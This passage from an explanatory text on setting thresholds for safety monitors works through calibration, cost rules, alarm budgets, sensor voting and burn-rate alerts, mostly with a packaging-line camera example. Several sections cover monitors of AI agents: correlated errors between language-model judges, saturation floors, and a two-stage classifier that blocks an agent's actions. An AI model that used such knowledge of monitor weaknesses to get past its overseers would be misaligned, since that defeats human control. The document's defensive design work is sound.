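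| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The stated probabilities were badly wrong, but their ranking was useful. About 71% of the time, a problem the model settled had a higher stated probability than one it did not settle. With enough cases, a correction could turn such scores into reasonable probabilities, but nine successes are too few to fit one with any precision.

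Correcting the scores can't help if they also fail to rank cases correctly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a model's stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

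None of these studies had a model estimate the probability that an AI agent's command was dangerous, and calibration on exam questions or conjectures may not carry over to that task. A designer should first check that the monitor's stated confidence separates dangerous commands from harmless ones, then calibrate it on labelled commands. The calibration applies only to that model and prompt, so the designer needs to redo it after changing either.

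### When hazards are too rare to calibrate on

The packaging line has about 52 dangerous situations a year, and many hazards are much rarer, so a team may have to launch a monitor with few or no real cases.

One option is to use the scores only as ranks and have people review the highest ones first. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group that checks up to five million public health figures a day for outbreaks and errors. Alert thresholds had produced tens of thousands of alerts daily, so the reviewers gave up on them and browsed the data by hand. With a ranked list and a new interface, they recorded events 54 times as fast as by browsing. Much of that gain came from the interface, since reviewers were also five or six times as fast with the full system as with a ranked list alone. Ranks suit this kind of work because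 a reviewer can stop whenever the remaining items look unimportant. A hard stop triggered by a camera watching a hand can't wait for a reviewer, so it still needs a threshold.

A team can also stage hazards, for example by putting a dummy hand near the moving parts, to help estimate sensitivity. Ordinary footage gives the false-positive rate, and the two rates together give a likelihood ratio. They can't give the base rate, which often matters more. If the dummy hand is easier to spot than a real one and the camera's true sensitivity is 60% instead of 80%, the strict setting's predictive value falls from 29% to 23%. But if the base rate could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the predictive value could range from 44% down to 7%.

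The team should give that range instead of a single figure, and do the same when it has a few real cases. At the strict setting, the camera makes ten stops in three to four weeks. If three are real, the observed share is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from 11% to 60%. If 29 of the first 100 stops are real, which would take about eight months to collect, the interval narrows to between 21% and 39%.

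The people who respond to stops should know how reliable the estimate is. If the screen shows "90% danger" when fewer than a third of stops are real, packers will have a reason to distrust the camera within weeks. "Three of the last ten stops like this were real" is more accurate and shows how little evidence there is. For a hazard that has never occurred on the line, the screen could show "Tested with a dummy hand only; no real cases yet". Packers might take such a stop less seriously, so the message should also tell them to look before restarting.

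## Setting the threshold from costs and from what responders can handle

Once a monitor gives calibrated probabilities, the designer still has to decide how likely danger must be before the monitor stops anything. One of the two main methods is to assign a cost to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The other is to start from the number of false alarms responders can handle and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that number.

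### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability of danger, C the cost of a false stop and L the expected loss from a missed hazard. If the camera stops the packaging line, the chance that the stop is false is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If the line keeps running, the expected cost is p × L. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

stop when p > C ÷ (C + L)

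Suppose a false stop costs €100 in lost packing and a missed hazard costs €50,000 on average. The cut-off is then 100 ÷ 50,100, or about 0.2%, so the camera should stop the line even when the chance that someone is in danger is only 0.3%.

Only the ratio of the costs matters. A miss (L) costs 500 times as much as a false stop (C), so the team should accept up to 500 false stops to prevent one miss. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) writes the rule as a cut-off for the likelihood ratio, equal to C ÷ L multiplied by the odds against danger. On the packaging line this is (100 ÷ 50,000) × 999, or about 2, so the camera should stop the line whenever a score is at least twice as likely in a dangerous situation as in a harmless one.

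Chowdhury and Tanvir applied the rule to computer-security alerts. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 9.1%. They also escalated every alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, because the model was unsure about those. This safeguard can't change any decision, because the rule already escalates every alert above 9.1%. A designer who wants to be more careful with borderline cases should also escalate alerts just below the cut-off.

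Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. They warn against counting the same risk twice, which is also easy to do on a packaging line. Suppose one in ten missed dangerous situations injures someone, at a cost of €500,000. If p is the probability of a dangerous situation, L is €50,000. If p is the probability of an injury, it already includes the one-in-ten chance, so L should be the full €500,000. Using €50,000 with the probability of an injury would set the cut-off ten times too high.

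The team also has to measure all its costs from the same starting point. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises a widely used set of loan data whose published costs break this rule. The cost is 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases because it lends nothing. Similarly, a true stop interrupts packing just as a false one does. If the team counts €100 for every stop, true or false, the cut-off becomes C ÷ L. This makes almost no difference when L is €50,000, but if L were €300, the cut-off would rise from 25% to 33%.

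### Marginal and average alerts

At the loose setting, 4.5% of the camera's stops are correct, compared with 29% at the strict one. The choice between the settings depends on the marginal alerts, the extra ones that the loose setting adds, even though the strict setting has the better average.

In the supplier's recordings, the strict setting corresponds to scores of 0.8 or more and the loose one to scores of 0.4 or more. The table applies the error rates from those recordings to the packaging line's 1,000 situations a week, one of which is dangerous.

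| Score | Dangerous situations a week | Harmless situations a week | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0.80 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 0.33% |
| Below 0.4 | 0.05 | 979 | 0.005% |

The loose setting adds the two middle rows, which contain 0.15 true stops and about 18 false ones. This means 0.83% of the extra stops are true, about four times the cut-off of 0.2%. The group from 0.4 to 0.6 is above the cut-off even on its own. The weekly costs confirm that the loose setting is cheaper and show what a middle setting of 0.6 would cost.

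| | Strict (0.8) | Middle (0.6) | Loose (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| False stops a week | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Cost of false stops | €200 | €503 | €1,998 |
| Expected loss from misses | €10,000 | €5,000 | €2,500 |
| Total a week | €10,200 | €5,503 | €4,498 |

Comparing the average share of true stops with the cut-off can also lead a team to set the threshold too low. Suppose an even looser setting caught 97% of hazards and flagged 5% of harmless situations. About 1.9% of all its stops would be true, nearly ten times the cut-off. But it would produce 30 more stops a week than the loose setting, and only 0.07% of those extra stops would be true, which is below the cut-off. The weekly cost would rise to about €6,500.

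For the same reason, nobody can work out a monitor's threshold from the share of its alarms that are false. Roulston and Smith show this for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004). If every forecast probability is equally common and forecasters warn at 20% or more, 40% of the warnings are false. The share would be 80% only if every warning came at exactly 20%, and many come at much higher probabilities.

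### Correcting for lost credibility

The calculation so far assumes that the camera is always on, but packers may bypass it after too many false stops. The active share is the proportion of running time in which the stop is working.

Suppose packers leave the camera on 60% of the time at the loose setting and 95% at the strict one. These figures are invented. The calculation assumes that hazards are equally common whether the camera is on or off, and that nothing else protects the packers while it is off.

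| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Active share | 60% | 95% |
| Hazards caught | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
| False stops a week | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| Cost of false stops | €1,199 | €190 |
| Expected loss from misses | 0.43 × €50,000 = €21,500 | 0.24 × €50,000 = €12,000 |
| Total a week | about €22,700 | about €12,190 |

The strict setting is now cheaper by about €10,500 a week, whereas without the correction the loose setting was cheaper by about €5,700. Dividing the total difference of about €16,200 by the 18 extra false stops shows that each extra false stop does about €900 of damage through lost protection, on top of the €100 in lost packing.

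The middle setting may be better than either of the other two. It would cost less than the strict one if packers left the camera active more than 85% of the time. That seems possible because the middle setting causes about five false stops a week, or one per working day, but only a trial on the line could confirm it.

Roulston and Smith made a similar correction for weather warnings, which people can ignore. In their simplest model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who act on a warning equals t, the probability at which forecasters issue it. If acting costs very little, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to t × (1 − t²), which is highest when t is 58%. If everyone acted on the warnings, the best threshold would be close to zero.

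They then varied how rare confident forecasts were and how intolerant people were of false alarms. When acting cost 1% of the possible loss, the correction could raise the best threshold from 1% to about 30% and cut expected costs by more than half, provided confident forecasts were common and people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, the saving was less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters could hardly ever issue.

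Hazards are rare on the packaging line too, yet in the invented example the strict setting costs 46% less than the loose one. The camera gives 80% of dangerous situations a high score, so the team can raise the threshold to remove most false stops and still catch most hazards. If the camera were worse at telling hands from gloves, raising the threshold would save much less.

### When the correction applies

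The correction applies when people can bypass the stop and do so more often as false stops increase. If nobody can bypass it, the active share is 100% at every setting, and the ordinary cost rule is enough. For example, a cloud provider could block the deletion of a live database on its own servers, where neither the AI agent nor its user could turn the block off.

Few stops are that secure. Even if users can't bypass a stop, managers can remove it, which permanently reduces its active share to zero. Its designer should therefore find out who could order its removal and how many complaints that would take.

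Making bypass harder is an alternative to raising the threshold. If a lock kept the camera always active at the loose setting, the weekly cost would return to €4,498. But packers might cover the lens, and maintenance staff, who sometimes need the line to move while they work near it, would need a safe way to do this, such as running the line slowly while they hold down a button.

If the camera's control system records when it is off, the team can calculate the active share by dividing active running hours by all running hours. The log won't show a covered lens, so the team also needs spot checks at random times. If 18 of 30 checks found the camera working, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 75%. That would be accurate enough here because, if the strict setting is active 95% of the time, the loose setting is cheaper only when it is active more than 83% of the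 time.

The share of running hours with the camera on can still give the wrong answer if hazards are concentrated in the periods when it is off. Suppose half of the dangerous situations occur while packers clear jams, and they always switch the camera off to do it. The calculation needs the share of hazards that occur while the camera is on, which would be at most half even if the camera were on for 95% of running hours.

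Factories rarely publish figures of this kind. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends tracking shelved alarms, which operators have temporarily silenced, but its table of targets has no figure for them. A team planning a new monitor will usually have to guess a range and see whether the decision changes within it. For the packaging camera, the loose setting is cheaper only if its active share is at least 87% of the strict setting's. The team can judge whether that is plausible without knowing either share exactly.

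How false alarms affect bypass is the least certain part of the calculation. Roulston and Smith say that how people respond to warning thresholds is "poorly understood" and may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold changes over time. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants decided whether to salt icy roads. False alarms had so little effect that the researchers found no evidence that reducing them would significantly improve compliance.

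Misses may also damage trust. Sawada and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose trust in warnings rose after each correct warning and fell after each false alarm or missed flood. As the forecasts became more accurate, the performance of the warning system depended more on how trust changed. They have not fitted the model to a real community, and they assumed that trust and memories of past floods carry equal weight. But the packaging calculation leaves out the effect of misses on trust. At the strict setting, packers may see the camera miss a hand several times a year, and could start to bypass it because they think it doesn't work.

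### Setting an alarm budget

An alarm budget is the number of alerts or false stops per shift or week that responders can handle. The designer chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within this budget, because a lower threshold catches more hazards. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, frames this as maximising the share of real hazards caught while keeping the false-positive rate at or below a fixed limit.

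Suppose a shift supervisor has half an hour a week to investigate stops, and a proper investigation takes five minutes. The supervisor can then handle at most six stops a week. The loose setting produces about 21, counting both true and false stops, which is far too many. The middle setting produces about 5.9, just within the limit. The strict setting is also within the limit, but it misses twice as many hazards as the middle one, and the limit doesn't require that.

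The designer needs only harmless recordings to apply this method, so it is useful when real hazards are too rare to calibrate on. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states that operators also choose the threshold by review capacity in practice, and cites earlier work on AI monitoring in which people could review only 2% of an AI system's task records. When misuse is rare, nearly all flagged records are harmless, so a limit on reviews is almost the same as a limit on the false-positive rate.

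Some monitors can't meet a given budget at any useful threshold. If the packaging camera gave its highest score to 1% of harmless situations, it would cause at least ten false stops a week at any threshold that still allowed stops. The team could stay within a budget of six only by never letting the camera stop the line. The same benchmark paper calls this a saturation floor. Monitors that give only a few different scores, such as a language model asked to rate danger from 1 to 10, are particularly prone to it. The remedy is a better monitor or a finer scale.

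An average rate of false stops can also hide clusters. Five false stops a week may be tolerable if they are spread out, but not if low sunlight causes all five on the same afternoon shift. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* distinguishes a limit on the overall false-positive rate from a limit that every group of tasks must meet. A packaging team could set a separate limit for each shift, but it would need enough recordings from each shift to check whether the limit is met.

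### The figures used in process plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants have the best-known alarm budgets. These come from the international standard IEC 62682, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191. The IChemE Safety Centre summarised the targets in 2021, before the current editions of IEC 62682 (*Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, 2022) and EEMUA 191 (*Alarm Systems*, fourth edition, 2024) were published.

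| For one operator | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | 20 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | 2.5% or less | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. According to VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, the highest manageable rate over long periods in the documents is two alarms every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. VanCamp, who worked for a control systems supplier and sat on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped draft them, and that they need more research.

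Research so far suggests operators can handle more than this for short periods. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments at Louisiana State University. Students running a simulated pipeline responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but more slowly to 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at higher rates. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, they took almost 26 seconds per alarm but had only 20 seconds for each, so a queue built up. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* also found that performance differed at 20 alarms in ten minutes and recommends no more than one a minute. It may describe the same student experiment, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

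Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reach a similar limit for emergencies in a different way. Earlier researchers had used video to time operators during simulated emergencies and estimated that they needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, they can handle roughly one alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes.

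In practice, control rooms met the target for normal operation much more often than the one for emergencies. Reising and Montgomery found that 37 operator consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third met the normal target of less than one, but only two came close to the emergency target of staying under ten at the worst moments, and those two may have had no emergencies. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because companies had data more readily available for their better consoles. Companies in the study also complained that the targets were "devoid of context", because they don't adjust for how complex a plant is or how much of it is automated.

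These figures are limits for alarms that a trained operator handles at a desk, and designers shouldn't apply them to hard stops. If packers need five minutes to investigate a stop, 12 stops an hour would leave no time for packing. The experiments also lasted an hour at most and measured how fast people responded, so they can't show how many false alarms people will tolerate over months before they stop believing the alarms. That limit is probably much lower for hard stops.

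Operators can still respond unreliably when a plant meets the targets. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that an ordinary safety alarm with an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A plant that needs a larger reduction must add other protection, even if its operators get few alarms.

### Choosing between the two methods

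An alarm budget is easier to set than a cost, but it doesn't account for severity. A team that relied on a budget alone would allow as many false stops for loose gloves as for trapped hands. It would also keep lowering the threshold until the budget was used up, even if the extra alerts were not worth investigating. The method in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) avoids both problems where people review individual cases. It ranks the cases by expected saving, and people review them in that order until the budget runs out or the next review would cost more than it saves.

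The cost rule has the opposite weakness, since it can recommend more stops than anyone can investigate. For the packaging camera, the uncorrected rule gives about 21 stops a week when the supervisor has time for six. If the extra stops go uninvestigated, packers will get used to restarting without looking.

A designer can use both by finding the cheapest threshold that fits the budget, then calculating how much a larger budget would be worth. Moving from the strict to the middle setting adds three false stops a week and saves about €4,700, while moving from the middle to the loose setting adds 15 more and saves only about €1,000. The company could pay up to €1,000 a week to have the extra stops investigated if packers would leave the camera on. If they would bypass it, the loose setting isn't worth having even with unlimited capacity to investigate.

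More review capacity can also do harm when people review alerts before the system acts on them. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a security team whose analyst recognised 90% of real attacks. Reviewing all alerts instead of 12% cut the chance of acting on a false alarm from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut the chance of catching an attack from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst dismissed some real attacks. The result depends on invented figures and on the assumption that the system acts successfully on every alert nobody reviews.

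### Pricing rare, grave harm

Many people object to putting a price on a lost finger or a death. Elkan points out that costs need not be in money. The rule depends only on their ratio, so the team can instead ask how many false stops it would accept to prevent one missed hazard. This is still a value judgement, but packers can discuss it more easily than the price of a finger.

The team may not need to know exactly how much a missed hazard costs. If the camera is always active, the loose setting is cheapest when a missed hazard costs more than about €30,000, and the middle one is cheapest between about €3,000 and €30,000. People who disagree about whether the cost is €50,000 or €500,000 should therefore choose the same setting.

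With the invented active shares of 60% and 95%, the strict setting catches more hazards and causes fewer false stops than the loose one, so it is better however much weight we give to injuries and false stops. Giving injuries more weight increases its advantage, contrary to the usual intuition that a more serious hazard calls for a more sensitive stop.

Researchers also disagree about whether people should minimise expected cost at all. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the classic rule often gives treatment thresholds that look implausibly different from the probabilities at which doctors actually treat. Other researchers have built models in which people try to avoid regret. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead add a weight for personal values, so that a patient who gives a treatment's harms twice the usual weight should accept it only at twice the usual probability. Such models may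 describe people's decisions better, but that does not show that the decisions are right, because a doctor's threshold might reflect a patient's values or just a fear of being blamed.

Low cut-offs are also hard to explain to the people who respond. At a cut-off of 0.2%, a stop can be the right decision even though 499 out of 500 such stops are false. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, describes villagers who hear a boy warn of a 5% chance of a wolf, find none, and conclude that he is an alarmist. Telling people the probability may help. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people made better decisions when they had probabilities, though still not the best possible ones.

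The cost rule is least useful for catastrophes. If a missed hazard would cost €50 million, the cut-off falls to 0.0002%. Even in the camera's lowest-scoring group, 0.005% of situations are dangerous, so the camera would have to stop the line for every situation it judged. The team also couldn't check such a small probability, because it would need about 1.5 million situations in a row without a hazard to be 95% confident that the true figure was below the cut-off. When the cut-off is this low, the team should stop adjusting the threshold and change the machine, for example by fitting a guard that keeps hands out.

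## Requiring a second source of evidence before stopping

With a single camera, a designer can usually reduce false stops only by missing more hazards. Requiring a second source of evidence can reduce false stops while missing fewer hazards, because a reflection that causes a false camera alert is unlikely to trigger a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything passing through them. However, the system may not act on a hazard that only one source detects, and waiting for the sources to agree takes time.

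### Voting between sensors

Process plants often combine sensors by voting. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* distinguishes two kinds of sensor failure. A safe failure, such as a broken wire, makes the sensor signal for a shutdown when nothing is wrong. A dangerous failure, such as welded switch contacts, prevents the sensor from signaling for a shutdown and goes unnoticed until the next test or emergency.

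A one-out-of-two arrangement shuts the plant down when either of two sensors trips. It still works if one sensor fails to trip, but either sensor can cause a false shutdown on its own. A two-out-of-two arrangement requires both sensors to trip, so one broken wire can't stop the plant, but one welded switch disables the protection. A two-out-of-three arrangement requires any two of three sensors to trip, and it tolerates one failure of either kind.

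The formulas below are simplified from the general ones in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020). In them, d is the rate at which a sensor develops hidden dangerous failures, s is its rate of safe failures, T is the time between tests and R is the average repair time. β (beta) is the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once, and it can differ between dangerous and safe failures.

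| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Rate of spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | dT ÷ 2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | ((1 − β)dT)² ÷ 3 + βdT ÷ 2 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-two | dT | 2((1 − β)s)²R + βs |
| Two-out-of-three | ((1 − β)dT)² + βdT ÷ 2 | 6((1 − β)s)²R + βs |

A hidden failure begins, on average, halfway between two tests, so a single sensor's probability of failure is dT ÷ 2. The squared terms are small because they represent two sensors failing separately, and for spurious trips the second has to fail before anyone repairs the first. The terms with β represent failures with a shared cause.

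Kenexis gives an example with a sensor that fails on 3.3% of the occasions when the plant needs it. Its figures leave out shared failures, so the last two columns of the next table add them. Those columns assume a β of 10% and the three-day repair time that the Kenexis figures imply if its trip rates are per hour.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | Years between spurious trips | Failure on demand, β = 10% | Years between spurious trips, β = 10% |
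|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 25 | 3.3% | 25 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.14% | 13 | 0.45% | 13 |
| Two-out-of-two | 6.6% | 39,000 | 6.6% | 250 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.43% | 13,000 | 0.68% | 250 |

If sensors fail independently, requiring two to agree nearly eliminates spurious trips. If one failure in ten is shared, the time between spurious trips falls from thousands of years to about 250, and adding a third sensor doesn't lengthen it. Shared failures also limit how much extra sensors protect against dangerous failures, in which the system doesn't trip when it should. In an example with three pressure sensors, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets β, the fraction of failures that are shared, at 10%, and these failures account for more than 90% of the sensors' probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508 recommends multiplying β by 1.5 when two of three sensors must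 agree, which raises that probability by nearly half.

### Voting on the packaging line

These formulas describe sensors that break, but an AI camera can also raise a false alarm while working properly, because the scene misleads it. Lundteigen and Rausand call this a false demand and give the example of a fire detector that mistakes reflected sunlight for flames. To estimate false demands, the designer needs error rates for each situation, not failure rates per year.

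Suppose each sensor on the packaging line has the camera's error rates at its loose setting (95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate), and that the sensors err independently. Two sensors both detect a hand with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, and both raise a false alarm with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. With three sensors, at least two detect the hand with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³, or 99%.

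| | One sensor | Either of two | Both of two | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99.75% | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 3.96% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| False stops a week | 20.0 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Predictive value | 4.5% | 2.5% | 69% | 46% |
| Dangerous situations missed a year | 2.6 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer hazards than a single sensor and causes far fewer false stops. Changing a single sensor's threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error.

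Whether two sensors that must agree are better than one depends on how much damage false stops do. The pair avoids about 410 false stops for each extra hazard it misses. With the costs used earlier for the packaging line, preventing one miss is worth up to 500 false stops, so the single sensor is slightly better if packers never bypass it. If 20 false stops a week lead them to switch it off, the pair is much better.

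Computer-security teams often act when any one detector raises an alarm, without requiring a second. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, using three detectors this way instead of one raised the share of attacks caught from 62% to 95%. Each detector had a false-positive rate of 5%, but their combined rate was 14%.

### When one cause fools several sensors

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several monitors err together. On the packaging line, low sunlight could dazzle two cameras, or a power dip could disturb both.

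Suppose a shared cause makes the second sensor repeat 10% of the first one's false alarms. The first sensor produces 19.98 false alarms a week, and the second repeats about 2.0 of them. It also matches 2% of the other 18 by chance, which adds 0.36. The pair now causes about 2.4 false stops a week instead of 0.4, and its predictive value falls from 69% to 28%. If all three sensors in a two-out-of-three arrangement shared the same proportion of false alarms, false stops would rise from 1.2 a week to about 3.

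A second sensor is worth having only if it repeats less than about 24% of the first one's false alarms. A single camera at its middle setting catches 90% of hazards, the same share as the pair, with five false stops a week. If the second sensor repeats more of the false alarms than that, the team could get fewer false stops by raising the threshold on one camera, without needing a second sensor.

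Hazards that both sensors miss matter most when either sensor can stop the line. If the second sensor also missed 10% of the hazards the first one missed, the either-sensor arrangement would miss about three times as many hazards as the table shows, though still far fewer than one sensor alone. An arrangement that required both sensors to agree would miss slightly fewer than the table shows, because the sensors' misses would overlap more.

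Agreement between sources can be weak evidence when they share equipment, as a false earthquake warning showed. On 4 December 2025, the ShakeAlert early-warning system sent alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), the alerts reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, and confused emergency managers.

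According to the US Geological Survey's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), ShakeAlert misinterpreted data from five seismometers. Three sent false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, the fourth was defective, and the fifth picked up local noise in a town. A single communications problem therefore accounted for most of the apparent agreement between stations. Software checks meant to catch such signals were not sufficient. The analysis is preliminary, and USGS does not say how many stations must agree before an alert goes out.

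A voting rule could count the three stations on the faulty link as one vote. A packaging team can do something similar by listing what its sensors share, such as lamps, power supplies, network cables, training data and maintenance staff. It should also run both sensors on the same recordings of harmless situations. In 5,000 such situations, the first sensor would raise about 100 false alarms. If the errors were independent, the second would repeat about two of them, so 12 repeats would be a clear warning that the sensors tend to fail together.

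### Shared errors between language models

When the monitor is a language model, the obvious second source is another language model. Several recent studies have found that different models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict.

They usually report an error correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two models always err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between ten models acting as judges. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average was 0.39, and nine models were worth about 2.2. Both estimates match a standard formula:

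effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. As k grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ r, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

In the nine-judge study, all nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of these unanimous mistakes came from models choosing the label "contradiction" too readily, although it was correct for only 16.5% of the items. A shared tendency to see problems that aren't there could make several AI monitors raise the same false alarm.

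The next table shows the effect of these correlations on the agreeing pair on the packaging line, with sensitivity held at 90%. The example in which the second sensor repeats 10% of false alarms corresponds to a correlation of 0.10.

| Error correlation | False stops a week | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.10 (packaging example) | 2.4 | 28% |
| 0.21 (average of ten judges) | 4.5 | 17% |
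| 0.39 (average of nine judges) | 8.1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.21, adding the second model is barely better than raising the threshold on the first, and at 0.39 it is worse. This is only an illustration, because the studies counted every kind of error on judging tasks and did not test monitors that detect rare dangers.

Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports stronger dependence among the most accurate models it tested, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

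The choice of which models to pair still matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined hard science questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong. One pair gave the same wrong answer to 2.1% of those questions, and another pair did so for 46.5%. A designer can't tell this from the models' names or overall accuracy, so Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples and choosing the voting method before using it on new data.

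Shared instructions can also cause shared errors. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions' outputs are combined by vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment in which such programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important cause. Two AI monitors given the same vague definition of a "dangerous command" may likewise misread it in the same way. But the paper also cites a finding that voting can be worthwhile without full independence, so a designer should measure how much it helps.

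Giving the monitors different evidence seems more promising than giving the same evidence to different models. Anthropic argues that checking an agent's actions complements reading its reasoning, because each may reveal intentions that the other does not. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic does not report a measured correlation between the two methods' errors.

### Agreement over time

A designer with only one sensor can require it to give the same result for some time before stopping the system. Google popularised a version of this for online services, where an engineer should get a call about a serious failure but not about a few lost requests.

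Suppose a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully over 30 days. Its error budget, the share of requests that may fail, is 0.1%. The burn rate is how fast the service is using up that budget, and at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes an alert that fires when the service would use 2% of its budget in an hour. The threshold is:

burn rate = (hours in the period × share of budget used) ÷ hours in the long window = (720 × 0.02) ÷ 1 = 14.4

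This corresponds to an error rate of 14.4 × 0.1%, or 1.44%. The alert then works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate over the last hour and over the last five minutes.
2. Divide each by 0.1% to get two burn rates.
3. Call the engineer if both are above 14.4.
4. Clear the alert when either falls below 14.4.

The long window shows that the failure is big enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still happening. If traffic is steady, a total failure lasting 30 seconds raises the hourly error rate to only 0.83%, which is too low to trigger the alert. A total failure lasting ten minutes triggers it after about 52 seconds. The alert clears about five minutes after the service recovers, whereas an alert based on the long window alone would continue for 59 minutes.

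For slower failures, the same method uses a six-hour window and a 30-minute window with a threshold of 6, equivalent to using 5% of the budget in six hours. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* suggests starting more simply, with one alert for using 2% of the budget in one hour and another for using 5% in six.

On the packaging line, two windows would suit a hazard that develops slowly, such as an overheating sealing bar. When the hazard is a hand approaching the machine, the system has only a fraction of a second to react. If the camera takes 20 images a second and has to detect the hand in three consecutive images, the stop comes a tenth of a second later than if one image were enough. A hand moving at two metres a second travels 20 centimetres in that time, so the camera would have to start watching 20 centimetres further out. More harmless movements occur there, which could cancel some of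 the benefit of requiring three images.

Repeated images share most of their causes of error. Requiring a detection in three images in a row prevents a flicker in one image from triggering a stop, but a reflection that lasts ten seconds will appear in all three.

### A fast filter followed by a careful check

A designer can reserve a careful but slow or expensive check for cases that a quicker or cheaper one has flagged. Anthropic's classifier for its programming agent, which the company described in March 2026, works this way. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The system blocks the action only if both stages agree that it should.

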